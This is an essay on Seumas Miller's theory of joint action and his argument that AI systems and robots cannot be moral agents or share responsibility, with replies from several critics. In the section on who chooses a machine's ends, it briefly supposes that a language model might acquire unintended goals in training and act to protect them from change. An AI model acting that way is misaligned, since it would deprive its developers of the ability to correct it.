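# Seumas Miller on whether AI systems can be moral agents or bear responsibility

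## What does Miller mean by joint action and joint responsibility?

Seumas Miller is a professor of philosophy at Charles Sturt University in Australia and a research fellow at the University of Oxford. He writes on social action and on the ethics of policing, war, business and cybersecurity. According to his staff profile, Charles Sturt University's *Seumas Miller*, his 22 books include *Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* (2010) and *Shooting to Kill* (2016), a study of how police and soldiers use lethal force. He also advised an international commission on military AI that launched its report at the United Nations in September 2025, according to the university's *Exploring Ethics in a Complex World* (2025).

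Miller holds that computers, robots and AI systems are not moral agents. A moral agent can recognise moral considerations, act for their sake and bear responsibility for what it does. Machines have functional states, which are internal states defined by their causes and effects, but on Miller's view they have no beliefs, intentions or moral understanding. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, therefore treats them as instruments and holds that only the people who design, own and operate them can be responsible for what the machines do. Because several people are usually involved, they bear that responsibility jointly.

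Miller uses "jointly" in a technical sense. It comes from a theory of joint action that he first published in 1992, expanded in his book *Social Action* (2001), and later applied to machines.

### The collective end theory

A joint action consists of individual actions that two or more people perform interdependently to bring about one outcome. Miller's stock example is two men lifting a piano onto a truck. Joint action is not inherently good, since a gang burgling a house also acts jointly. Australians who get out of bed at the same time in the morning do not act jointly, because they are not trying to achieve anything together.

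Miller calls his account the collective end theory. Call the two men Adam and Ben. They perform a joint action if and only if five conditions hold:

1. Each acts intentionally. Adam lifts one end of the piano and Ben lifts the other.
2. Each does his part if, and only if, he believes that the other has done his part, is doing it or will do it.
3. Each has the same end, that the piano should be on the truck, and lifts in order to realise it.
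4. Each truly believes that both of them are doing their parts, and the belief is mutual: Adam has it, Ben has it, each believes that the other has it, and so on.
5. Each also believes, truly and mutually, that the dependence in condition 2 and the shared end in condition 3 are in place.

The conditions are not met if Ben trips and his shoulder happens to raise his end of the piano, because he has not lifted it intentionally. They are also not met if Adam wants the piano on the truck while Ben only wants it out of the doorway, because the two lack a common end, even though the piano moves in the same way.

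Miller adds that the dependence in condition 2 holds only relative to the end. Suppose Adam also lifts heavy objects for exercise. He might then lift his side of the piano even if Ben didn't turn up, but he would not be doing it to load the truck. And if Adam stops caring whether the piano gets onto the truck, Ben's lifting gives him no reason to go on.

Miller calls the outcome that Adam and Ben aim at a collective end. A single state of affairs must satisfy everyone who has the end. Two men who each want their own piano on their own truck have similar ends, but satisfying them would take two different events. The ends must also depend on one another, so that each man has his end only because the other has it too. Neither Adam nor Ben can load the piano alone, so it would be pointless for either to aim at loading it unless the other did too.

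Miller illustrates this dependence with a case that lacks it. Two soldiers come under fire from a single armed drone, see it at the same moment, and both shoot at it. Each soldier's end is to destroy the drone, and its destruction would achieve both their ends. They share an end, but it is not a collective end, because either soldier could destroy the drone alone and so would have the same end if the other were not there. If only simultaneous fire from two sides could bring the drone down, and both soldiers knew it, their ends would be interdependent, like those of the piano movers.

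People can act jointly even when each could achieve the end alone, as when two friends wash the dishes together. In *Joint Epistemic Action*, Miller (2018) says only that participants typically could not achieve the end alone, or could do so only with difficulty. He usually cites this inability to explain why their ends depend on one another, but it is not one of the five conditions. In the same paper, he allows for weaker and stronger cases. Some participants are firmly committed to the end, others barely, and some merely hope that the rest will do their part. But if Ben holds a door for Adam without sharing Adam's end, or without even knowing what it is, he assists Adam but does not act jointly with him.

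### Why Miller calls the theory individualist

A collective end, despite its name, is a kind of individual end. It exists only in the minds of Adam and Ben, and each has it as his own. Neither needs to intend anything about what the other does. Adam intends to lift his side and believes that Ben will lift the other. Miller calls the theory relational as well as individualist because the two men's ends depend on each other, even though no mind or will exists beyond their own.

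The philosophers John Searle and Margaret Gilbert reject this view. Searle holds that people who act together have "we-intentions", such as "we intend to win the war", which cannot be reduced to "I intend" plus beliefs about other people. He still places these intentions in individual minds. On Miller's reading, Gilbert goes further and ascribes the mental state to the group itself. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, she gives the sentence "We did something horrible" a non-distributive reading, on which it describes what we did together and cannot be broken down into what each of us did. Miller thinks it can be broken down, as long as we keep the links between the parts.

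Miller's main argument against the collectivists is that an individualist account is more economical. He tests it on elections, which collectivists often say individualists can't explain. Suppose Smith beats Jones. Jones's voters took part in the process that put Smith in office, but they weren't aiming at that result, so it can seem that only the electorate as a whole chose Smith. Miller replies that Smith's supporters had the collective end that Smith should win, while Jones's supporters had a rival collective end. Everyone who voted or stood in good faith also had the end that whoever got the most votes should win. He calls such an arrangement a joint institutional mechanism, in which people supply inputs and an operation on those inputs produces a result that the participants need not have aimed at.

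Miller argues that if individual ends can account for voting, then irreducible we-intentions are probably unnecessary elsewhere too, and by Occam's razor philosophers should drop them. This is a reason to prefer his theory, but it does not refute theories that rely on we-intentions. Raimo Tuomela, another collectivist, thinks that an intention to act together *as a group* is more than each member's wish to promote the group's goals. Miller answers that acting as a member of a group is simply acting on an end that one has interdependently with the others. The real dispute is over whether Miller's account leaves anything out, and the voting case does not settle it.

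### From joint actions to institutions

Miller extends his account of joint action to organisations, which he says typically act through a layered structure of joint actions. *Social Institutions*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a battle. The members of a mortar squad jointly operate a mortar to destroy enemy guns, pilots jointly strafe enemy soldiers to give air cover, and an infantry platoon jointly advances to take and hold ground. Each of these joint actions has its own collective end. Together they make up a larger joint action whose collective end is to defeat the enemy, and in which the squad, pilots and platoon are treated as if they were single participants. In the simplest case, every contribution is necessary and all of them together are sufficient. Miller concedes that real organisations usually require some threshold of contributions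 instead, and that the threshold is vague.

One objection is that many employees work for the wages and do not care about the organisation's ends. Miller replies that people can also perform "quasi-joint actions", in which they act for individual ends. He adds that a collective end can be implicit in what people do even if no one has formulated it. The first reply makes employees who work only for pay a less clear case of joint responsibility than the piano movers, because Miller says that joint responsibility arises from joint action.

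In Miller's vocabulary, an organisation is an institution when it has a moral dimension, which comes chiefly from the ends it serves. The features described so far don't make an organisation good or bad, since a criminal gang can have a layered structure too. Universities, hospitals and police forces exist, or ought to exist, to provide collective goods such as knowledge, health care and security. Many of these goods meet needs, which Miller distinguishes from desires because needs are objective, can be satisfied by a limited amount, and lead to harm if unmet. Needs therefore give rise to moral obligations. A community has a collective responsibility to see that people have food and safety, and institutions are its main means of doing so.

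On Miller's account, the rights and duties of an institutional role derive partly from the good that the role serves. A police officer has a right to arrest offenders partly because arrests contribute to the security of the community. What the officer may do is also limited by moral principles that are older than any police force, such as the principle against taking innocent life. So a large part of what defines the role of police officer, doctor or combatant is moral, and someone who could not have moral duties could not fully occupy it.

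Searle, by contrast, thinks these rights and duties exist because people collectively accept rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", as the rules of chess create the bishop. Miller's counterexample is a skilled surgeon who transplants hearts in a country where transplants are illegal. The surgeon has no institutional right to operate, but can still do what surgeons do, and the patients' need for new hearts is still a reason to do it. Miller concludes that the ability and the need come before the official rights. He reports Searle's reply that the idea of a right may make no sense outside an institution, in which case Miller has the order backwards. The surgeon case shows that the activity can exist without official recognition, but it is weaker evidence that moral rights can.

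### Joint responsibility

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) distinguishes causal, moral and institutional responsibility. Anything with causal powers, including a volcano or a robot, can be causally responsible. Moral responsibility is responsibility for actions and outcomes that matter morally, and Miller reserves it for human beings. People have institutional responsibility, which includes legal responsibility, because of their roles.

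He explains these with the example of a drone strike. A soldier on the ground reports that a man in the distance is digging and appears to be planting a bomb. A drone flies over and sends close-up pictures back to its crew. The crew members who analyse the pictures correctly judge that the man is a terrorist laying an explosive device. The commander gives the order, and the operator fires and kills the man. Miller considers this one joint action, although part of it is finding something out and part is firing a weapon.

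The soldier, the analysts, the commander and the operator are jointly morally responsible for the killing. Each is individually responsible for his or her own contribution, and also individually responsible, together with the others, for the outcome. Miller and Bossomaier (2024), in *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility*, hold that a collective responsibility of the Australian government, for example, attaches neither to the government as an entity nor to each member regardless of the rest. The first point separates Miller from the more usual notion, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains, associates blame with groups instead of discrete individuals. On Miller's account, members cannot escape blame by assigning it to the group. The account does not cover the two soldiers who fired independently at the same drone, because they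 did not act jointly. Each is responsible for what he did.

People can be responsible for an action without being to blame for it. In the drone case, Miller presumes that the participants deserve praise because they saved innocent lives. A person can also be morally responsible without being institutionally responsible. Under the rules, the commander alone might be institutionally responsible, because the commander accepted the analysts' finding and gave the order, but all the others would still share the moral responsibility. Miller says that a superior's authority does not necessarily cancel the responsibility of subordinates.

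Miller also distinguishes "prospective" responsibility for what one has to do from "retrospective" responsibility for what has happened. Before the strike, the operator has a prospective responsibility to make sure the drone hits its target once the order comes, and the analysts have a joint one to identify the man correctly. An analyst who was supposed to check the pictures and didn't is then retrospectively responsible for the failure. Institutions can assign prospective responsibilities by design, and in Miller's view this can create moral responsibilities that nobody had before.

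### The 2008 chapter on information technology

Miller applied the theory to computers in *Collective Responsibility and Information and Communication Technology*, a chapter in *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* (2008), edited by Jeroen van den Hoven and John Weckert. He observed that philosophers writing about collective responsibility had concentrated on outward behaviour, such as damaging the environment, and had said little about responsibility for acquiring and spreading knowledge. Those writing about responsibility and computers, he noted, had concentrated on individuals. The first part of the chapter uses the notions of collective ends and joint mechanisms to analyse how people communicate, store and retrieve knowledge with computers. The second part discusses collective responsibility for that process.

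Miller's later paper suggests how looking something up can be a joint action. Detectives on a murder case each do part of the work, such as identifying the blood on the victim, and all share the end of finding out who the murderer is. The paper also treats profiling with computer databases as a joint institutional mechanism, like voting. That would explain how people can act jointly through a database and still get a result none of them had in mind.

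In their introduction to the 2008 volume, van den Hoven and Weckert summarise Miller as concluding that the relevant human players, such as systems designers and software engineers, "and not the computers", have collective moral responsibility for any knowledge that results from the process. They call the conclusion about computers nontrivial because philosophers were then debating whether computers could themselves be morally responsible. Laurinda Harman, in a review of the book, takes from the chapter that large databases and data mining increase people's moral responsibility for their decisions. In the next chapter, by contrast, Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers find substantial similarities between computer systems and human surrogate agents. They argue that such systems can count as moral agents, but leave open whether they could also be responsible.

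Miller's account excludes computers from the group responsible for the outcome because it requires every participant to act intentionally, and he claims that no computer does. The structure of joint action does not by itself decide between these chapters, since collective ends and layers of cooperation could in principle link any beings that have ends.

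## Why does Miller deny that AI systems are moral agents?

Miller excludes machines from joint responsibility for three reasons, which he often gives together: robots have no beliefs or intentions, they cannot choose their ultimate ends, and they cannot recognise moral considerations or act for their sake. Each reason supports an argument that, if sound, would be enough on its own.

The critics discussed below oppose this kind of view without naming Miller. Two philosophers do name him, but in work on topics other than machines. Cath (2020) examines his account of know-how in *Seumas Miller on Knowing-How and Joint Abilities*, and Hammond asks in *Distinguishing joint actions from collective actions* whether a corporation can act without its members acting jointly. Keith Miller, a different author, criticised machine moral agency with Deborah Johnson in *Un-making artificial moral agents*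 (2008).

### Do machines have beliefs and intentions?

One argument concerns the states inside the machine:

1. A moral agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. They are intentional states, which means that they are about something, and whoever has them could in principle be conscious of them.
2. Robots and computers have only functional states, and they are not conscious.
3. So robots and computers are not moral agents.

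The words "in principle" allow for beliefs that a person holds without thinking about them. Adam still believes that pianos are heavy while he is asleep, because he could bring the belief to mind.

In his paper on autonomous weapons, Miller says that a weapon's computer can be a "controlling agent". It can use data to direct the weapon, select among options, correct itself through feedback and work with some independence from its operators. Miller denies that these abilities amount to belief. A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, might reply that a state which registers the target's position and steers the weapon accordingly is already a simple belief. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Miller asserts the difference between functional and intentional states more than he argues for it.

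Thomas Powers, who wrote the 2008 chapter on surrogate agents with Johnson, argued in 2013 that computers could in principle have intentional states. He starts from Donald Davidson's theory of action, on which a person acts for a reason when a belief and a favourable attitude together cause the action. For example, Smith embraces Jones because he wants to seem warm and believes that an embrace will achieve this. For Powers, a moral agent is anything that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a being whose harm matters morally. He thinks we would be tempted to call a computer a moral agent if it represented where Jones was standing and that Jones was to be killed, and these states caused it to kill him, but not if it killed him because an electrical surge had switched the wrong circuits. Similarly, he thinks that if Smith tripped and struck Jones by accident, we would probably not treat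 Smith as a moral agent in that event.

Powers only partly accepts the objection that any meaning in a computer comes from its programmers. He agrees that this is true of the sentences on a screen, which mean something to the people who read them, but he thinks a computer's internal states could have meaning of their own. Inspecting circuits won't reveal a reason, but neither will inspecting neurons, and we judge other people's reasons by what they say and do. Miller should therefore explain why he demands more of computers. Powers is less convincing when he argues that intentional states do not need consciousness because a book has content without being conscious. By his own distinction, a book's content depends on its readers, so the example can't show that something unconscious has intentional states of its own.

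*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) gives a better argument for the same conclusion. Philosophers explain belief as an internal representation, as a pattern of behaviour that makes sense to an interpreter, or as a state with certain causes and effects. Felt experience is not part of any of these theories. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Miller can accept the example, since Kaitlyn could become conscious of her belief. But he still needs to explain why a belief must be able to become conscious, when the main theories of belief don't include that condition.

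Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the dispute by defining moral agency without requiring a mind. On their definition, an agent changes its state in response to stimuli, can also do so without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of observable features people use to describe it. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on those features, and evil if any action violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports their comparison with dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a morally significant action, and people can correct a dog that behaves badly, but they do not generally hold it morally responsible. People could likewise modify or delete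 a bad program.

Miller could accept most of this, because he already holds that robots cause good and bad outcomes. He uses "moral agent" to mean a being that can be responsible, but Floridi and Sanders do not. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a less demanding sense borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of responsibility and rights do not arise. Calling a program a moral agent in that sense does not contradict Miller's denial.

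### Who chooses a machine's ends?

Miller also argues from the source of a machine's goals:

1. A rational agent, in the strong sense, can choose its ultimate ends.
2. Humans program a machine's ultimate ends into it, and the machine selects only the means.
3. So a machine is an instrument and not a rational agent in the strong sense.

Miller concludes that machines can't make the judgements that morality often requires, such as whether an end justifies the means. He thinks choosing an end includes working out what it consists of. The Allies wanted to win the Second World War, but that end left open whether winning should include dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Truman and many others had to decide as circumstances changed, and Miller argues that no system trained on data about earlier bombs and wars could have predicted the result in any detail.

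The word "programmed" fits a factory robot better than a language model. Developers choose a language model's training data and the behaviour that training rewards, but they do not write its goals line by line, so training could produce goals that nobody chose.

This possibility weakens the claim that machines merely receive their ends from people. It does not show that a machine can choose an ultimate end, because a model could acquire a goal in training that its developers never intended and that it did not choose. A model might also act to protect its goals from change, but that would be a means to achieving them, and Miller accepts that machines can select means.

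Humans do not obviously choose their ultimate ends either. Evolution and upbringing give people a concern for their own happiness and their children's safety long before they can reflect on it. Miller himself says that anyone who makes a judgement more or less unavoidably aims at truth, and he counts this as acting for the sake of an end. If so, people can act for the sake of an end they did not choose, and a machine's inability to choose its ends does not by itself disqualify it. Miller would need to explain what makes an inherited end a person's own. He might say that people can reflect on their ends and revise them, but this raises the question of whether a machine could too.

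Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives a different answer, comparing the design of a machine to the secret manipulation of a person. If X leaves Y only options that will hurt Z, Y can still be responsible for hurting Z, provided that is what Y really wanted. But if X plants the desire to hurt Z in Y's mind, Y is not responsible, even though Y acts as Y wishes. Courtenage thinks all machines are in this second situation, because their designers determine the beliefs and desires they act on.

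On this view, adding randomness does not help, since the designers decided that the machine should follow the random result. Letting the machine rewrite its own code does not help either, because it evaluates possible changes by standards that come from the original design. Companies are also designed, but Courtenage holds that they can be responsible because they consist of people whose wills lie outside the design. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue similarly in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that a robot's history would deprive it of the autonomy needed for responsibility, even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires.

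Courtenage agrees with Miller that today's machines are not responsible, but denies that this is because they lack consciousness. People hold companies responsible without thinking that companies feel anything. The comparison with manipulation has a weakness, because X wrongs Y by overriding desires that Y already had, and a new machine has no earlier desires to override. It is more like a child, whose parents shape its desires from the beginning and who can still grow up to be responsible. Courtenage makes a similar concession, that a robot instructed only to make people happy, and left to learn how, might be under weak enough influence to count as free. Courtenage does not say how weak the influence must be, but if there is such a threshold, being designed does not by itself rule out a machine's responsibility.

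### Can a machine act for a moral reason?

The argument on which Miller relies most is about moral motivation:

1. A moral agent recognises moral properties, such as innocence or justice, and acts for the sake of moral considerations.
2. Machines cannot recognise moral properties, and they do not care about anyone or anything, including themselves.
3. So a machine can conform to a moral rule but cannot act for its sake.

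Miller uses "caring" to mean an attitude that combines moral beliefs, intentions and emotions and moves a person to act. He takes from Kant the distinction between conforming to a rule and acting for its sake. A robot that does not shoot a civilian complies with the rule against killing, but not because killing is wrong. Miller therefore denies that machine learning could ever be moral learning. A weapon that hits fewer civilians after an update has become better at responding to physical features but has not gained moral discernment.

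Semler replies that a being without feelings could still act for moral reasons. It would have to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and act differently if they were different. Suppose Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or a slower path and injure nobody. To respond to the moral reason, he must notice the risk of injury, count it against the quicker path, and be able to change his route because of it. Pity might help him, but Semler sees no reason he must feel it. As for caring, an agent without feelings could still desire that other people do well.

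Semler supports this with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. The zombie has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. Semler asks why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. The example will not persuade Miller, because it assumes that something without consciousness can know that an act is wrong. Semler grants that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness and that the argument is partly speculative. The example still exposes a gap in Miller's case, since he says only that beings without moral emotions are "arguably" incapable of moral judgement.

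Language models make the question less abstract because they can discuss moral considerations at length. Semler accepts that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately, but does not think accurate use is enough to possess a concept. A being with moral concepts should also be able to recombine them in new thoughts and to tell moral norms from conventions. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) adds that a system can generate the sentence "action A is better than action B" without doing A. A responsible agent must be able to act on its judgement.

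Researchers could test for both. They could give a model pairs of cases that differ only in whether an injured person had consented to the risk, and have it both answer questions and act with software tools. If its choices still depended on consent in unfamiliar cases and when the wording changed, that would be evidence that it responds to a morally relevant feature. But the model might not be acting for the sake of that feature. Training might have taught it to do what people approve of, and people usually approve of respecting consent. To check this, the researchers could add cases in which people would not approve of respecting consent. Even if the model passed, Miller could say that it had found a better substitute for the moral property. His denial would then predict nothing about how the model will behave and would rest entirely on the claim that machines do not care.

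### Programming a substitute for morality

Miller considers the more modest aim of making machines comply with moral principles they do not understand. He holds that moral properties cannot be reduced to physical ones, so programmers would need non-moral proxies, which are physical features that a machine can detect and that usually accompany the moral property. He mainly argues against Ronald Arkin, who has tried to show that autonomous military robots could obey the laws of war. Arkin has also argued that they might behave better than soldiers because fear and frustration would not affect them.

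The laws of war forbid combatants to kill innocent civilians deliberately. Miller (2019), in *Machine Learning, Ethics and Law*, suggests that a programmer might replace this rule with "Do not fire at bipeds if they are not carrying a weapon", and add a similar exception for bipeds who are not wearing a specified uniform. The substitute permits too much, because it would let a robot shoot a badly wounded soldier who still has his rifle and uniform but may no longer be able to fight. In his 2025 paper on robots, Miller lists five obstacles to finding a better rule.

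1. The correlations are unreliable. Uniforms mark out soldiers in a conventional war, but spies and terrorists try to look like everyone else. There are too few of them for machine learning to find dependable patterns, and they can change their behaviour once they know which patterns their enemies are using. Some correlations are reliable because people follow a shared convention, such as driving on the left, but then nobody needs AI to discover them.
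2. Moral considerations conflict. Soldiers, doctors and parents face situations in which two clear rules disagree, no clear rule applies, or the right thing to do is to ignore the rule. Many of these situations never recur in the same form.
3. Moral principles depend on one another, so a programmer cannot find a separate proxy for each.
4. A precise rule needs a sharply defined setting, such as a single firefight. Considerations from outside that setting, such as another battle or the war as a whole, can override the rule. Miller thinks that adding rules about when to apply the rules would only repeat the problem at a higher level.
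5. Moral principles are general and need adjusting to each setting. Fairness requires different things of a teacher marking essays and a police officer questioning suspects, and proportionate force means one thing for police in peacetime and another for soldiers in battle.

The third obstacle is clearest in the laws of war. The principle of discrimination forbids combatants to target civilians or expose them to unnecessary risk. A risk is unnecessary if the attack is not militarily necessary, so applying discrimination requires applying the principle of necessity too. Proportionality requires that unintended civilian deaths not be out of proportion to the attack's military value, so it depends on both discrimination and necessity.

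Commanders have to apply these principles to battles and whole wars as well as to single shots. In Miller's example, winning a battle by bombing from the air may kill more civilians today than taking the ground with infantry, but it may also inflict such heavy losses on the enemy that fewer civilians die in later battles. A robot that counted only the civilians near its present target would miss this. It also could not look up the war's aim, because winning a war, unlike checkmate, has no fixed definition.

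Miller thinks learning from examples would not solve the problem. Past wars differ too much in their weapons, tactics and aims, and some armies have applied the principle of discrimination far more carefully than others. Researchers would have to decide which past attacks count as lawful, so they would build their own moral judgements into the machine. Miller thinks something similar has happened in Gaza, where he says the Israeli military seems to have used AI targeting systems with an extremely permissive version of proportionality.

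Miller's objections are strong against a list of programmed rules but weaker against systems that learn from large amounts of human writing, including writing about ethics and war. Such a system can take a description of the wider campaign into account without needing a separate rule for every setting. Miller says that the interdependence of the principles is "evidently" not algorithmic. But a trained neural network runs on an algorithm even though nobody has written its judgements down as precise rules, so the failure of precise rules does not show that no algorithm could apply the principles. The shortage of good examples from past wars is still a reason to doubt that any current system applies the laws of war reliably.

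Human soldiers also have to judge innocence from physical evidence, such as clothing, movement and what someone is carrying, and a disguised terrorist can deceive them too. So the irreducibility of moral properties doesn't by itself distinguish people from machines. Miller has to answer that a soldier understands the moral property the evidence indicates, which makes the dispute once again about moral recognition.

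### Unable by nature, or only so far?

Miller says he is discussing only existing technology. In 2019 he acknowledged that AI had recently proved some sceptics wrong about playing Go and diagnosing moles, but said that no evidence could yet confirm or refute claims about future systems. He repeated the restriction in a 2025 paper, but there he also calls robots "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions, which sounds like a claim about what robots are. He adds in parentheses that, "if it is insisted", the claim covers only the current and near generations.

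If Miller is describing the robots of 2024, his evidence may be good, but others must recheck his description as the technology changes. If he means that no robot could ever be a moral agent, he needs to show that no arrangement of functional states could amount to believing or caring. The irreducibility of moral properties does not show this, because human brains are physical too and Miller thinks humans recognise moral properties.

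At least one part of Miller's description of robots is out of date. He wrote that they lack general intelligence and are restricted to "specialised tasks governed by precise rules" in circumscribed domains, and he used this restriction to explain why they cannot adjust general moral principles to new settings. General-purpose language models can write software, translate and discuss ethics without a precise rule for each task, so his explanation no longer holds for the most capable systems. His claim that machines do not care about anything does not depend on the restriction, and a wide range of abilities is not evidence against that claim.

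## Can a robot be a partner in joint action, or only an instrument?

Machines might act jointly even if they are not moral agents, because Miller's definition of joint action contains no moral concepts. A gang of burglars, for example, can satisfy it. In his article on robots, accepted in December 2024, Miller replaces both men lifting the piano with robots and considers what is left of the joint action. He calls what one robot does a "doing", a neutral word that implies no intention, and what two robots do together a "joint doing".

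### Two robots and a piano

Only some of the five conditions of joint action have a counterpart in the robots:

| What the two men need | What the two robots have |
|---|---|
| Each lifts his end intentionally. | Each lifts its end, without an intention. |
| Each lifts if, and only if, he believes that the other has lifted, is lifting or will lift. | Each robot's lifting depends on the other's, and they adjust to one another. |
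| Each has the end that the piano should be on the truck. | Each has the function of putting the piano on the truck. |
| Each truly and mutually believes that both are doing their parts. | Nothing, unless the mutual adjustment counts. |
| Each truly and mutually believes that the dependence and the shared end are in place. | Nothing. |

Miller adds that neither robot directs the other or merely assists it. They are also not doing two separate jobs that happen to fit together, as they would be if one robot carried pianos to the truck and another lifted any piano it found there. People programmed both robots, so neither chose its function.

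The programming makes the robots less interdependent than the men. Adam aims to load the piano only because Ben does too. If engineers gave one robot a different function, the other would keep its old one unless they had programmed it otherwise. The robots' movements depend on each other, but it is the engineers who have a reason to give one robot the function only if the other has it too.

Suppose that only Ben is a robot. Adam lifts his side in order to load the piano, and the robot lifts the other side in the service of its function. Miller calls the two lifts together a joint "action/doing", provided that a single state of affairs achieves Adam's end and fulfils the robot's function. He thinks his individualist theory handles the case better than Searle's or Gilbert's. A collectivist would have to attribute a we-intention either to both Adam and the robot or to some entity consisting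 of the two, and Miller doubts that either makes sense. On his own theory, Adam's end is just in Adam's mind. But a collective end also has to depend on someone else's end, and the robot has none. Miller accepts that tasks like this are analogous to joint actions but not, strictly speaking, joint actions.

### Why a robot can have a job but not an office

Robots that repeatedly perform the same joint doings can occupy what Miller calls a simple organisational role. His example is moving and storing furniture in a warehouse. The robots would have to cope with some variation in circumstances, and their work would have to depend on other roles in the organisation. He also imagines three large sets of military robots, each performing its own joint task, with a central robot coordinating them. This arrangement would reproduce the layered structure he finds in a human army.

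None of these robots would be a soldier, because being a combatant is an institutional role and a robot has no moral duties. In his article on autonomous weapons, Miller says that putting robots into such roles by giving them legal rights and duties would be impossible, or at least extremely dangerous. An autonomous weapon has no moral right to kill enemy combatants, even if the law gives it a legal right to do so.

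Robots are also outside institutional authority, which Miller distinguishes from causal control. A commander has legitimate power over a soldier, who can owe obedience and be asked to justify his actions. A commander can make a robot stop, but the robot owes the commander nothing and cannot justify its actions. A robot that ignores an order has malfunctioned rather than been insubordinate.

Miller's remaining reason is that people in institutions have to work out what their vague collective ends require, as Truman and others did with the atomic bomb. Military and intelligence staff planned the attack and estimated its consequences, scientists and engineers built the bomb, and aircrews dropped it. Miller holds that people at several of these levels made discretionary judgements, and that robots could have taken part only as instruments.

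This argument covers fewer roles than the argument from duties, because the decision to drop the bomb was unique, while many officials mostly apply settled aims to familiar cases. Miller concludes only that robots could not fill many of the "key" roles. A language model can also propose and compare ways of making a vague aim more precise, which is part of what the planners did. Miller would have to say that proposing an interpretation of the end is different from deciding on it, and that only someone who can judge whether the end justifies the means can decide.

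### Analyst and Operator

By October 2025, Miller doubted that robots could perform even joint doings. In his article on autonomous weapons, he simplifies the drone strike to two people, Analyst and Operator. Analyst studies the pictures and tells Operator that the man is laying a bomb, and Operator fires. Operator will fire only if Analyst reports this, and Analyst would not report it without expecting Operator to fire. They share the end that the man be killed if and only if they know he is laying a bomb, and neither would have that end unless the other did.

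Miller then imagines both of them as robots. Robot Operator still depends on robot Analyst, but Analyst could identify the man whether or not Operator was going to shoot. The dependence runs only one way, and each robot has its own "end". Miller concludes that this is a "quasi joint doing", not a genuine one.

Miller applies different tests to the human and robot cases. In the human case, Analyst's decision to *report* depends on Operator. In the robot case, Miller asks whether Analyst could *identify* the man without Operator, but a human analyst could do that too. Engineers could also make the two robots depend on each other by programming Analyst to send its report only when Operator signals that it is ready to fire. The robots with the piano already depend on each other, since neither can lift it alone.

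### Do two machines deadlock?

Another of Miller's arguments concerns a weapon that fires only if two controllers both pull the trigger. For two machines to control it jointly, he says, each would have to pull if and only if the other does. But two pulls cannot each cause the other, and if each machine waits for the other to pull first, both will wait forever. Engineers could break the deadlock by letting one machine control the other, for example with a one-way veto, but then control of the weapon would no longer be joint. Miller thinks people can escape such deadlocks because they have free will and can negotiate as equals who respect one another.

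The deadlock arises only if each machine must wait until the other has already pulled. Miller's own condition for joint action is weaker. Adam may lift because he believes that Ben has lifted, is lifting or will lift. Two people lifting a piano would face the same deadlock if each had to wait for the other to go first, but they can avoid it by counting to three. Miller denies that machines have beliefs, but a joint doing does not require any. A functional state that predicts what the other machine will do could take the place of a belief.

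Computers can also coordinate by exchanging messages. Suppose each machine signals "ready" when it has identified the target, and fires at noon if it has received the other's signal. Neither machine's firing causes the other's, because the signals cause both. Neither machine controls the other, and either can prevent the attack by not sending its signal. If signals can get lost, no procedure that ever lets the machines fire can guarantee that both will fire or neither will. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. Two people with unreliable radios face the same problem, so it does not distinguish people from machines.

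In the piano case, Miller accepted that people had programmed the robots' function and still called the result a joint doing, which weakens the possible reply that the engineers who wrote the procedure are the real source of control. Neither one-way dependence nor deadlock has anything to do with morality, so they give him no reason to limit his new doubt to killing and other morally significant tasks, which he had already ruled out for robots in the earlier article. His earlier position is better supported than his later one, in which he says only that robots "might not" be capable of genuine joint doings.

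Successful coordination does not make the machines joint agents in any richer sense. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that AI researchers have had formal models of joint action since at least 1990, but that these models typically assumed the conditions for collective agency rather than deriving them.

### People and machines as a single agent

In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (2009) defends "extended agency", the view that whatever is needed to carry out an action is part of the agent. He rejects the division between people who act and the instruments they use. On his view, when a student finds a book through a library's online catalogue, the agent is the student together with the database, hardware and software.

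Hanson calls the resulting kind of responsibility "joint responsibility". Miller uses the term for responsibility that each of several people has together with the others, whereas Hanson uses it for the responsibility of a whole that includes things as well as people. In Hanson's example, one murderer provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and another runs the victim down with a car. Hanson accepts that only the two murderers have awareness and free choice, and that the car is not responsible by itself. But Hanson argues that without the car there would have been no killing for anyone to be responsible for, and concludes that the responsibility lies with the murderers and the car as a whole.

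The philosopher Ronald Giere replied to an earlier paper of Hanson's in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008), arguing that being causally necessary for an outcome is not enough to make an object morally responsible for it. Hanson's later version technically avoids this objection by assigning responsibility only to the whole. But Hanson still has to explain why being necessary makes something part of the responsible whole. The victim's running into the street was also necessary for this murder, and nobody thinks the victim shares responsibility for it.

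Hanson has a better argument from cases in which people cannot separate a computer's contribution from their own. Eurotransplant, for example, uses computers to rank patients waiting for organs. If such a system also learned from experience, Hanson thinks we would eventually be unable to tell which part had done what, and would have to hold the people and the computer responsible as a whole. Miller does not need to separate the contributions, because joint responsibility in his sense covers the whole outcome. But he must still show that the people acted jointly, which is harder when some of them never knew what the system would learn.

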